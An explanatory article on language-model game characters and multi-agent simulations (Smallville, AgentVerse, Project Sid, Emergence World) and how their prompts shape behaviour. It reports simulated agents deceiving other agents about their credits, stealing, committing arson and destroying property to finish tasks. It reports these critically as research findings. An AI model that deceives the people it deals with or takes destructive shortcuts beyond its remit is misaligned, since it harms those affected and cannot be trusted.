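# Game characters driven by language models: how they behave together, and how role instructions go wrong

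## How a language model is made to play a game character

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that no human player controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or a monster. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly treats a character as an NPC if players do not directly control what it does. For most of the history of video games, designers wrote NPCs' lines and behaviour before release. Since about 2023, researchers and some studios have used large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a given text, to generate characters' speech and choose their actions while the game runs. An LLM character is any character that works this way, whether it is an NPC or belongs to a player. Designers steer such a character mostly by describing it in ordinary prose, and many of the problems with LLM characters,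 alone or in groups, start with something the description leaves out.

### Scripted characters

The older methods differ in how much they let a character react. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir, 2025) starts with the simplest, a fixed cycle of behaviour that repeats whatever happens. A finite-state machine gives the character several modes and triggers for switching between them, so a guard can patrol until he notices the player and then follow. A behaviour tree arranges many small decisions in a hierarchy, so designers can build larger repertoires and reuse branches in other games. All three require the designer to foresee each situation, and large trees produce errors in situations that nobody foresaw. Utility AI scores every available option with a formula and picks the highest. It copes better with surprises, but it needs something to score, so it suits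 winning a fight better than behaving like a plausible innkeeper. Scripting a character is laborious, but the designer knows every line the character can speak.

### One turn at an inn

A language model keeps no record of the game between calls, so a surrounding program has to supply everything it needs each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness builds the text that goes into the model (the prompt), processes the answer and keeps track of the state. It goes through these steps once for each turn a character takes.

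Take an invented innkeeper, Marta. Her role instruction, the text that tells the model who the character is and how she should behave, has three lines. A traveller called Oswin has just paid for a room, and the harness assembles this prompt:

```
ROLE
You are Marta, who keeps the Grey Heron inn.
You are warm with guests and proud of your ale.
You want a quiet house and every bill paid.
```

RECENT CONVERSATION
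Oswin asked for a room. Marta offered the one over
the stable for four coppers.

MEMORIES
Oswin stayed last winter and left without paying for supper.

WORLD STATE
Common room, evening. Present: Marta, Oswin, the guard Hale.
Within reach: bread knife, cash box, bell for the watch.

ACTIONS
give(item, person), take(item), move(place),
ring_bell(), attack(person, item), none()

EVENT
Oswin puts four coppers on the counter.

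Answer with one line of speech and one action.
```

Real templates are similar but tend to use more forceful wording. One in *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) contains an order never to break character and slots for the persona, the character's current state, the game's worldview and the dialogue so far.

A character's only memory is often the recent conversation. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality interrogation game with a suspect and a police partner, in which the harness sent the entire chat log to the model again with every question. The system in *Empowering NPC Dialogue with Environmental Context Using LLMs and Panoramic Images* (2026) clears its log at the end of each session, so an innkeeper built this way would greet Oswin as a stranger the next evening.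 For the line about last winter's supper, the harness needs to retrieve a few entries from a separate store. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, ranked stored memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, according to The Decoder.

The last two blocks come from the game. The world state describes the place, the objects and the other characters, and the action set lists what the game will let Marta do. From all this the model might return:

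```
{"speech": "That's the room. Last winter's supper was two more.",
 "action": "take", "item": "four coppers"}
```

The harness has to check the proposal before anything changes in the game. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a strict way to do this. The program writes a proposed change to its files only if the change has the right format, the character has permission to change that part of the world, and the game's rules allow it. Marta's action passes, so the coins move to her, and both the speech and the action go into the log that the harness will use to build the next prompt.

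Other designs divide the work differently. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir let the model choose only a goal from a list, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* (2025) uses one prompt to select the game functions to call and a second to write the dialogue. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplayer game from the company Kotoko AI. The game's harness compares the model's wording with the names of 378 ready-made behaviours and runs the closest match. If even the closest is too different, the harness runs a safe default instead, as it did when a test input asked a character to teleport to another dimension.

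The check covers only what the game records. Huang and colleagues saw an NPC's missing finger switch between the left and right hands over a 24-turn session, because no file stored which hand it was. Marta's remark about the supper is also only prose, so the check does not compare it with anything.

### A thief comes in

Suppose instead that a hooded stranger lifts the cash box and walks to the door. Marta's three-line role instruction doesn't mention theft or violence, but the harness still requires a line of speech and an action, so the model has to choose them without specific guidance. It could have Marta ring the bell, or offer the stranger an ale, as she is warm with guests. It could also return `attack`, with the stranger and the bread knife as its arguments. This would pass the check too, since the knife is within reach and attacking is on the list, perhaps because the guard needs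 it. The check establishes only that an action is possible, so whether the action fits Marta's character depends on the role instruction and on what the model has learned about innkeepers.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts omit. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each contained half of a task's requirements, and scored the outputs on the missing half. In 41.1% of cases, the model met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances (for a game character, an example would be "If someone steals, ring for the watch"). Behaviour on missing requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt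 as behaviour on stated ones, and was more likely to get worse when the model's developer released an update.

None of those tasks was a game, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would play Marta. Yang and colleagues say models are weaker on conditional requirements because these concern corner cases that are hard to predict. That explanation applies better to games, which are full of corner cases that players go looking for. Writing a line for every case creates another problem, because in the same experiments models followed each listed requirement less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%.

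Even when the designer specifies a trait, the description doesn't determine how strongly the character will show it. Korkiakoski and colleagues made their suspect an Australian exchange student, and the first version, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, used so much slang that it was hard to understand. They switched to GPT-4 Turbo and revised the prompts before their user study in April 2024.

A newer approach starts from the premise that developers cannot anticipate every situation. In *Demonstration of MANA* (Tahmasbi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a developer takes over an NPC's body in Minecraft and acts out how it should behave. A language model then condenses the recording into a persona and a set of rules. After the developer had shown a farmer fleeing from zombies into a shelter, the farmer refused a player's invitation to come out and play football at night. The demonstration replaces the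 handwritten role instruction, but a model must still interpret the resulting text and fill its gaps. In one scenario, the developer never spoke as the hunter, but when a player asked whether it was vegan, the hunter answered no, because it hunts. That guess was good, but the paper is a demonstration and does not measure how often such guesses are good.

### Several characters in one room

Hale, the guard, has his own role instruction and his own turn. When Marta's turn ends, her words and action go into the prompt of everyone in earshot. Suppose Marta's memories include the unpaid supper, and the model has her shout that Oswin is robbing her. Hale's next prompt contains the innkeeper's accusation and, unless the world state lists who is holding the cash box, no evidence against it. Hale seizes Oswin. The arrest goes into Marta's next prompt, where it seems to confirm her accusation. This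 wrongful arrest is a small case of emergent behaviour, a pattern among several characters that no single instruction specifies.

Guo and colleagues report this kind of spread in their own game. During development, characters fixated on narrow premises or proposed inappropriate or impossible actions, and in shared rooms these failures spread from one character to the next. The researchers work for the company that makes the game. They give no counts for these early failures, so their report shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

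Research outside games has produced mixed findings on whether errors grow as they pass from model to model. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how a false claim by one model can enter the prompts of others, be taken as evidence and gain credibility through repetition. In the experiments of *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), however, unsupported claims became rarer at each step along a chain of models, although factual accuracy and answer quality also fell. A later model needs some reason to doubt a claim before it can correct it, and Hale's instruction does not tell him to check what Marta says. The game could provide that reason by recording the box's location in the world state.

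Marta and Hale are NPCs, whose instructions the studio writes. Guo and colleagues' game has no NPCs. Every character belongs to an online player and disappears when that player disconnects. While the player is connected, the character acts by itself, though the player can "whisper" a short phrase to influence its next move. A character that behaves badly embarrasses its owner, who can also step in. Research agents operate in Minecraft or a simulated town, often with a task such as finding diamonds, and the only human involved may be the experimenter. They are built mostly the same way as game characters, but no players provoke them, so they are weaker evidence of how a released character will behave.

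### Instructed and uninstructed harm

Whether harmful behaviour is a fault depends on whether the role calls for it. Harmful behaviour that the role calls for is instructed harm. In one of Tahmasbi and colleagues' scenarios, the developer demonstrated an aggressive character, Fletcher, by attacking zombies and creepers on sight, and the deployed Fletcher hunted them by itself, as intended. With roles like this, the fault can be that the model refuses to play them. *Story Shaping* (2023) had to leave the role of "Thug" out of a text-game experiment because ChatGPT, in January 2023, would not generate output for it.

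Uninstructed harm is harmful behaviour that the role does not ask for. If Marta stabs the thief, that is uninstructed harm, even though `attack` was in her action set, because the set only lists what she is allowed to do. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) cites a real report in which GPT filled the gaps in short personality prompts with unintended violence. The distinction is not always clear. If Marta's instruction had included "protect the inn at any cost", the stabbing would be a fair reading of it. Classifying a case therefore requires seeing the role instruction, but only 10 of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues analysed publish their prompts in full.

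Harmful behaviour can come from the harness as well as the model. When Guo and colleagues tested their matching step with the harmless request "take a photo with them", the closest behaviour it found was sexually explicit.

### What researchers have built so far

Mian and colleagues' paper is a systematic mapping study, a survey that searches for papers by fixed rules and counts their features. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus for work from January 2022 to February 2026, screened 377 records by title and abstract, and kept 42 papers. The paper reports 384 records before duplicates were removed, but its figures for the three databases add up to 377. Its definition of an NPC includes research agents, and only 20 of the 42 papers concern characters that players meet.

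| Feature | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Role instruction as the means of constraining the character | 37 |
| Output in a structured format | 33 |
| World state supplied to the model | 29 |
| Recent conversation in the prompt | 25 |
| Long-term memory | 13 |
| Guardrails that run during play | 2 |
| NPCs that talk to each other in a game-like setting | 2 |

The most important difference here is that 37 designs rely on a role instruction, while only 2 have a guardrail, a component outside the role instruction that checks or blocks what a character says or does. A guardrail could stop Marta from using the knife even though the game's rules allow it. Nearly all of these designs use the role instruction for that job too, which Mian and colleagues consider cheap but easy for a hostile player to get around. The two exceptions are a mystery game, *Killer on Board*, and a simulation that teaches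 child safety, which nobody has stress-tested against hostile input.

The two designs in which NPCs talk to each other are Generative Agents and MetaAgents, a simulated job fair. This is a strict count. The study also classes 15 papers as multi-agent systems, several of them social simulations, so the number could be higher under a broader definition of a game. By any count, very few academic papers cover NPCs dealing with one another in front of a player.

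Some of what is missing exists outside the three databases, which leave out technical reports from industry, workshop papers without published proceedings, and some preprints. If a studio had run LLM characters for millions of players but described the work only on its own website, the counts would not include it. Guo and colleagues' account of a live multiplayer game came out in April 2026, two months after the search closed.

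## Simulated towns where characters formed groups

Three research teams put groups of LLM characters into game worlds and watched what they did together. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) filled a small town with 25 characters, one of whom was planning a Valentine's Day party. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) had two or three characters craft items in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and build with blocks. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) ran societies of between 10 and more than 1,000 characters in the same game. The characters ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the figures below are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

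All three teams describe at least some of the behaviour they saw as emergent, but the researchers may have written that behaviour into the prompts. If the designer tells a character to throw a party, the party is no surprise, though it may still be surprising that other characters come. Each result therefore has to be checked against the text the characters started with.

### How a generative agent remembers and plans

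Each resident of Smallville, the town that Park and colleagues built, began with a paragraph describing an occupation and some relationships. The harness split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as a memory. From then on it also stored, in plain English, whatever the character did or noticed, down to an empty refrigerator. This list soon became too long for a prompt, so the harness scored every memory against the current situation and passed on only the best:

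```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the memory when it is stored. For relevance, the harness converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. The formula can weight the scores differently, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

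Suppose Marta, the innkeeper, has only three memories when Oswin walks in. The arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oswin left without paying for supper | 300 | 0.22 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| A guest complained about the ale | 24 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Marta wiped the counter | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

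The memory of the unpaid supper ranks highest even though Marta has not thought of it for 300 hours. Retrieving it also resets the time since it was last recalled, so it will score higher the next time Oswin appears. In a town of such characters, a grudge or a piece of gossip becomes easier to recall each time it comes up.

Reflection turns memories into opinions. The harness triggers it when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks which general questions it could answer from them. It then retrieves relevant memories, asks the model for conclusions, and stores these as new memories. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Without reflection he picked Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in the dormitory, but with reflection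 he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Planning keeps a character's behaviour consistent over the day. The model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. When a character notices something, the model decides whether the character should react and, if so, rewrites the rest of the plan. Hearing an invitation in a café can likewise change what a character does the next day.

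### A party and an election

Isabella, who works at the café, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Sam started out intending to run for mayor. At first, no other character knew about either plan. Two game days later, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 characters. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about his candidacy. The researchers checked each "yes" against the character's memories and found the conversation it came from, so none of the characters had made it up.

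Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating the café. Maria helped her and then invited Klaus. Five of the twelve invited characters came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go. In another interview, Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party.

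The starting text included the party's host, time and place, and Maria's crush on Klaus. But nobody instructed the guests to come, Maria to help with the decorations, or anyone to pass on the news about Sam. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests helpfully, made the characters too cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and by the end she was telling people that she was very interested in literature. Characters this agreeable will probably organise a party more easily than people would.

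Park and colleagues answered the objection with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. They interviewed characters with and without different kinds of memory, and 100 people ranked the answers by believability. On a scale that converts rankings into ratings, the full system scored 29.89, compared with 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 when the character could not use its memory stream at all. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 22.95. Without access to her observations, one character denied knowing an acquaintance whom she could otherwise describe.

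This is good evidence that the starting paragraph alone does not produce the characters' answers. It's much weaker evidence about the party, because every interview took place after the full system had run the town. Park and colleagues did not rerun Smallville without reflection or planning, since the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. Nobody knows, then, whether the party needed those components, or how many guests would have come in a second run. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars, which helps explain why there was only one. (Emergence World later ran five towns for fifteen days.)

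### Jobs and taxes

Ahn and colleagues worked for Altera, the company that built the characters in *Project Sid*, so they were reporting on their own system. Minecraft runs in real time, and a character that stops to think can't respond to a threat. Altera's architecture, PIANO, therefore runs ten modules at once, including memory, speech, goals and physical skills. The modules all read and write a shared record of the character's state.

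When speech and action run separately, a character can say one thing and do another. In one of the researchers' examples, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module produces "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO addresses this with a central controller that receives a condensed version of the character's state, makes the main decisions and sends them to the other modules, so that the character's speech matches its actions.

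To study jobs, Ahn and colleagues put 30 characters in a village for 20 minutes. All of them had the same personality and the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each character considered what the others were doing and updated its own goal. The researchers later used GPT-4o to assign each character a job title based on these goals. The jobs included farmer, miner, engineer and guard, and the characters mostly kept the same one. Their actions matched their titles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences.

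Although the characters shared a personality, their starting text partly set up this result. Their memories listed farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ores, which suggest particular jobs. The prompt for choosing a goal also told each character to keep its current goal unless it had finished it or had none, so a character that obeyed would appear to have a steady job. When the researchers changed the village's goal to creating a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and an artistic village produced curators and collectors.

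In the ablation, which removed the module that let characters form profiles of one another, the characters had similar jobs and did not keep them. The personality, village goal and list of places were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. If the instruction to keep a goal was also in both versions, it was not enough to make the jobs last. The characters seem to have divided the work because they could see what the others were doing, although the instructions had already given them most of the jobs to choose from.

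The tax experiment had 25 voters, three influencers who campaigned for or against taxation, and an election manager. The law required voters to put 20% of their belongings in a community chest whenever a tax period was announced. Halfway through each 20-minute run, after the voters had given feedback and voted on amendments, the manager issued a revised law. There were no police, because characters to enforce the law would have complicated the experiment.

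Before the vote, characters paid about 20% in tax. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new law set the rate at 5–10% and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The researchers ran each condition four times and added two controls. In one, they collected feedback but left the law unchanged, and payments stayed level. In the other, they removed the social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose after the vote whether the influencers were for or against the tax.

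In the sample role instruction for an anti-tax influencer, 20% is "incredibly high" and the rate should be around 5–10%. The new law set the same rate, so the voters probably didn't arrive at it themselves. The influencers were also instructed to approach others and win their support. The voters were persuaded, though the instructions didn't guarantee that.

The characters' obedience is less impressive given the control runs, in which the law stayed the same. Influencers campaigned in those runs too, but payments changed only when the written law changed. To a language model, a law supplied by the harness is more text about how to behave, much like a line in the role instruction. The characters may have been following an instruction they had helped to rewrite, without being committed to their society's rules.

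### Twenty priests and their converts

Ahn and colleagues placed 500 characters in and around six towns for two and a half hours, in the largest experiment they analysed. Twenty of the characters were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests' instructions described them as determined to convert as many people as possible, unable to stop inviting others, and skilled at using people's interests to draw them in.

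The researchers counted a character as a direct convert if it ever mentioned "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it only mentioned "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts rose steadily and were still rising after two hours, while priests and converts carried the words to other towns.

This measure tracks the spread of vocabulary and is weak evidence of belief. A character who replied "I want nothing to do with your Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and one who suggested spaghetti for dinner as an indirect convert. Converts could never lose that status, so the totals could never fall. The instructions supplied both the doctrine and the preaching, so the run showed that other characters repeated the words of 20 persistent preachers. There was only one run, with no comparison run in which the priests were less motivated or absent.

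Another result from the same run was less heavily seeded. Characters in the town of Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater, although no instruction gave either town a theme. Ahn and colleagues read this as separate cultures developing. Chance could also have played a part, because a language model had generated the personalities at random and each town started with only about 33 characters. A few keen gardeners might have been enough to make ecology a common topic in Woodhaven. A language model also compiled the list of 13 cultural themes, and one of them, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", describes an error in the agents that makes them fixate on a single resource.

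### How ties form

In Smallville, Park and colleagues asked every character about every other and counted a tie when both characters in a pair knew of each other. They report that network density, the share of possible ties that exist, rose from 0.167 to 0.74 over two days. Twenty-five characters can form 300 pairs, so about 50 pairs knew of each other at the start and about 222 at the end. Characters invented only 6 of their 453 answers about knowing someone. However, two characters who had only exchanged a greeting in the park would count as tied.

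Ahn and colleagues studied how much characters liked each other, as well as whether they were acquainted. They gave 50 characters different personalities and left them in Minecraft for more than four hours. A language model then rated how likeable each character's written traits were and, separately, how much the other characters liked it, based on their notes. Among characters with at least five acquaintances to judge them, each extra point of written likeability went with 0.37 extra points of liking, compared with 0.16 without the social modules. Introverts also received fewer ties than extroverts. So the characters could pick up one another's personalities from conversation, but those personalities came from the role instructions, and the pattern of friendships largely reproduced them.

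Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) removed one form of seeding in *Learning to Make Friends* by starting the characters with no ties. The characters use a simulated social media platform. In the first round, each one has to publish a post because it knows nobody. After that, it can post, comment, send a private message or do nothing. Characters like or dislike what they read, and they adjust the strength of their ties after each round.

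Rewards replace the missing ties. Each character has a task based on a reason that people use social media, such as seeking information or emotional support, and a formula scores how well it did. The reward for social interaction is:

```
reward = (1 − β) × (comments and messages it sent ÷ its number of actions)
       + β × (comments and messages it received ÷ everyone's comments and messages)
```

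Here β sets how much receiving contact counts compared with making it. The character sees its latest reward before planning its next actions, and an optional "coach" can offer a tip. Schneider and colleagues report that coached characters settled into stable patterns of interaction and formed networks with some properties of real online communities.

No character is told whom to befriend, so the particular ties are less scripted than Isabella's party. But the wish for contact is scripted, since a character with the social task earns points for every comment it sends or receives. The researchers justify this by saying that without explicit rewards, characters fall back on greedy behaviour that lacks the variety of real social life. If so, the scoring may explain much of the general tendency to form ties, and the shape of the network is the more interesting result. Smallville's characters met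 one another without any such reward, though their descriptions had already given many of them families, friends and colleagues.

### Helping, conforming and destroying

The characters in AgentVerse had much shorter role instructions. Chen and colleagues described each one only as "an experienced Minecraft player" and gave the group an item to craft, such as paper, a painting, a book or a bookshelf. In each round, the characters discussed the task until they agreed, and another model extracted each character's assignment from the discussion. Each character then carried out its part using Voyager, an existing program that plays Minecraft by breaking a task into smaller steps. Afterward, the characters received an evaluation of what they had collected and completed, for use in the next discussion.

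The characters often helped one another. Alice and Bob needed three sugar canes to make paper, and Alice proposed to collect them while Bob waited, but Bob suggested they both collect them. In another case, Alice had the sugar canes and Bob had the crafting table, so Alice offered to drop her canes on the ground for him. When Charlie struggled to find leather, the other two finished their own work and offered to help. Charlie also conformed to the group's goal. He had wandered off to craft things nobody needed, but returned to the task after Alice and Bob criticised him.

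Conformity can also lead a group to wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 agent sometimes gave up a correct answer because another agent wrongly criticised it. They attributed roughly 10% of the errors on that test to this behaviour and did not see it with GPT-4.

The setup encouraged the agents to help each other. The group had a shared goal, a discussion for dividing up the work and feedback about unfinished parts, so offering to help Charlie was close to what the task required. Chen and colleagues measured how groups compared with single agents on tasks such as writing code, conversation and using web tools, but no ablation shows which part of the setup produced the helping in Minecraft.

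The destructive behaviour is harder to trace to the instructions. Occasionally, instead of gathering raw materials for an item, a character attacked another character or destroyed a village library to get what it needed. Breaking a bookshelf in Minecraft yields books, so a library is a quick source of them. This was uninstructed harm because the role instruction didn't call for it, but nothing in the instruction prohibited it either. The instruction didn't cover other characters' safety or anyone's property, just as Marta's instruction doesn't cover thieves.

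These cases show that GPT-4 characters could do such things during an ordinary crafting task, which is useful to a designer who wants to know what to guard against. But Chen and colleagues give no count, so "occasionally" might mean one run in five or one in five hundred. The cause is also uncertain. They describe the characters as seeking efficiency, which fits the shortcut, but the model may also have treated the library as unowned scenery, as many human players do. Telling these explanations apart would require many runs of the same task, some with an added line saying that the library belongs to the villagers, and a group of human players for comparison.

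## Emergence World: five towns run for fifteen days

In spring 2026 Emergence AI, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, ran five simulated towns for fifteen days each and logged every punch, theft and arson. Chen and colleagues had not counted attacks in Minecraft. Four towns each ran on a single language model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. Every town started with the same ten characters, map and rules. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that two towns lost all their characters and two kept all ten alive. All six authors work for Emergence AI.

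Emergence AI built the towns for research, without players, but each character's prompt has much the same parts as Marta the innkeeper's.

### How the towns worked

Each town had more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library, a police station and homes. The clock and weather followed New York's, and characters could read real news and search the internet. The characters had more than 120 tools, which correspond to the entries in Marta's action set. Some tools worked only in certain places, so a character had to walk to the library before researching something.

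Every prompt showed the character's knowledge, self-care, energy and influence as percentages. Energy fell constantly, and a character whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and was only possible at home. Everyone started with three credits. To earn more, characters presented their achievements at a monument called the Victory Arch and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them. The prompt listed the other residents' locations and approximate wealth.

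A proposal at the town hall passed if 70% of all characters voted for it. A separate model then carried it out, which could mean amending the constitution, adding a tool, or creating or deleting a character. Characters died only if they ran out of energy or were deleted by a vote, so a punch could not kill anyone directly. Theft could still be dangerous because it took the credits a victim needed to recharge. Arson forced everyone out of a building, which could be someone's home, for four hours.

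Akkil and colleagues say that explicit rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the texts they published only partly support this. The constitution's five original articles mention none of these acts. The prompt calls physical violence criminal and theft illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act. None of the published rules bans lying, and the researchers elsewhere class deception among acts that break no explicit rule.

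The same texts also gave characters reasons to misbehave. The line about violence comes at the end of a list of ways to restore influence, which include punching and intimidating people. The arson description reads "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gives a vengeful character a reason to use it. Another part of the prompt, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", warns that empty talk and passive observation use up energy and influence. In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby objects that the simulation is itself a context and asks what kind of world the characters started in. Judging by the prompts, that world rewarded dominance and penalised inaction. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

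### What happened in each town

The paper counts only completed punches, thefts and arsons as crimes. It plots most of the totals without giving the numbers, so the crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a company post from May 2026. The other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
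| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 12 | 15 |

The Claude characters passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this stable deliberative governance, although anything above 85% counts as rubber-stamping on their own scale.

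These characters committed no crimes, but they did lie. Several told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, while the town's records showed unspent credits in their accounts. The researchers looked for lies in all five towns by having a language model flag suspicious actions, then checking the flags against the records. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags were confirmed, and some of the false alarms were characters truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. The Claude town's total of 18 lies looks worse than it is, because one lie told to five neighbours counted five times and the total covers fifteen days. The daily rate was about the same as in the Grok town, which had four lies in about four days.

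In the Grok town, fighting began within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back, and about an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole his credits. All ten characters were dead after about four days. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report from Avaz, lists 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons among the town's 183 crimes. The town featured in news headlines, including that of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, which contrasted Grok's crimes and extinction with Claude's safety.

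But the Gemini characters committed crimes about as often as the Grok characters. Their 683 crimes over fifteen days come to roughly 4.6 per character per day. The Grok rate was the same if all ten characters lived for four days, and higher if some died early. Crimes made up a slightly larger share of all actions in the Gemini town (5.3%) than in the Grok town (4.6%).

The Gemini characters survived this and the Grok characters didn't, so violence alone is a poor explanation for the Grok town's collapse. One Grok character, Mira, told the others that she was dying and needed one credit, but she had about 15 and never recharged. Some of the deaths may have come from this kind of failure. Similarly, the GPT-5-mini characters committed only two crimes but were all dead within seven days because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to do what they needed to survive. They also never voted,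 although there were proposals to vote on.

The mixed town was the busiest, with the most votes and the most public writing, but only three of its ten characters survived. Crimes rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. There is a simpler explanation in the company's own post, according to which the plateau came when the other seven characters died.

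The survivors then approved a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Over several days they adopted a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer. Nobody had told them to prepare a welcome, so this is a good example of emergent behaviour. It also shows several characters treating a false entry in the world's records as fact.

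### Mira and Flora

The best-known episode involves Mira, a behaviour analyst, and Flora, a resource strategist, who both ran on Gemini 3 Flash in the mixed town. According to Avaz, they became romantically involved and then began burning buildings. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese account, says that they formed an alliance, took power, set fire to public institutions and then fell out. Mira finally cast the decisive vote for her own removal. In her diary, which Emergence AI quotes, she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

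Some accounts, including *Emergence World* by aigovernancelead, wrongly place the story of a character's deletion in the all-Gemini town. All ten characters there were alive at the end of the published run.

The paper's figures confirm that Mira and Flora did most of the damage. Flora committed 114 of the 237 violations it counts in the mixed town and Mira committed 102, which together make 91%. The details, including the number of fires, are less reliable. The paper counts 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another, and it doesn't explain why its total for the town is 115 lower than the company's. Counting failed attempts or threats could produce differences like these. It's still fairly safe to conclude that the two characters committed most of the violations, since no plausible recount would change that.

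Emergence AI describes the vote as an agent voluntarily taking part in its own termination, but Mira could not have removed herself alone. With ten characters alive, a proposal needed seven votes, so hers could be decisive only if six others had already supported her removal. With fewer alive, the number would be lower, but most of the town still had to agree. Mira's support for her own removal is harder to explain than the town's willingness to expel an arsonist.

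Mira's diary entry is weak evidence of why she agreed. The harness asked characters to keep diaries, and a language model that has just voted to remove a character can write a dignified reason for the vote, whatever caused it. It would help to know how Mira had voted on earlier removals, and whether she would vote the same way if the researchers restarted the town from the day before.

### What the characters had been told to do

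Akkil and colleagues publish all ten role instructions, and some involve more conflict or manipulation than the job titles suggest. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", was told to manufacture productive conflict, including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, was told to take what he could and to trade, expose or weaponise information. Flora was told to ensure that doing nothing had bad consequences, and to use her resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Mira was told to run social experiments, set up tests of trust, and learn to predict the others well enough to bring about specific outcomes. Kade, the risk researcher, was told to take risks that others avoided and bet resources on uncertain outcomes.

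The short summaries in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's public code repository, are milder than the full instructions. In them, Anchor "sparks honest debate" and Mira designs experiments to understand what drives behaviour. A reader of only these summaries would classify Anchor's punches as uninstructed harm, but the full instruction comes close to calling for them.

The ten instructions were the same in every town, so they can't by themselves explain why one town had no crimes and another had 683. (The prompts differed slightly, because each told the character which model powered its "brain".) But the instructions did affect how the characters spent their time, as three examples show.

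| Character | Claude town | Grok town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Proposed a tax on inaction | Told Anchor that "tax evaders pay first", then stole his credits | 114 violations, running on Gemini |
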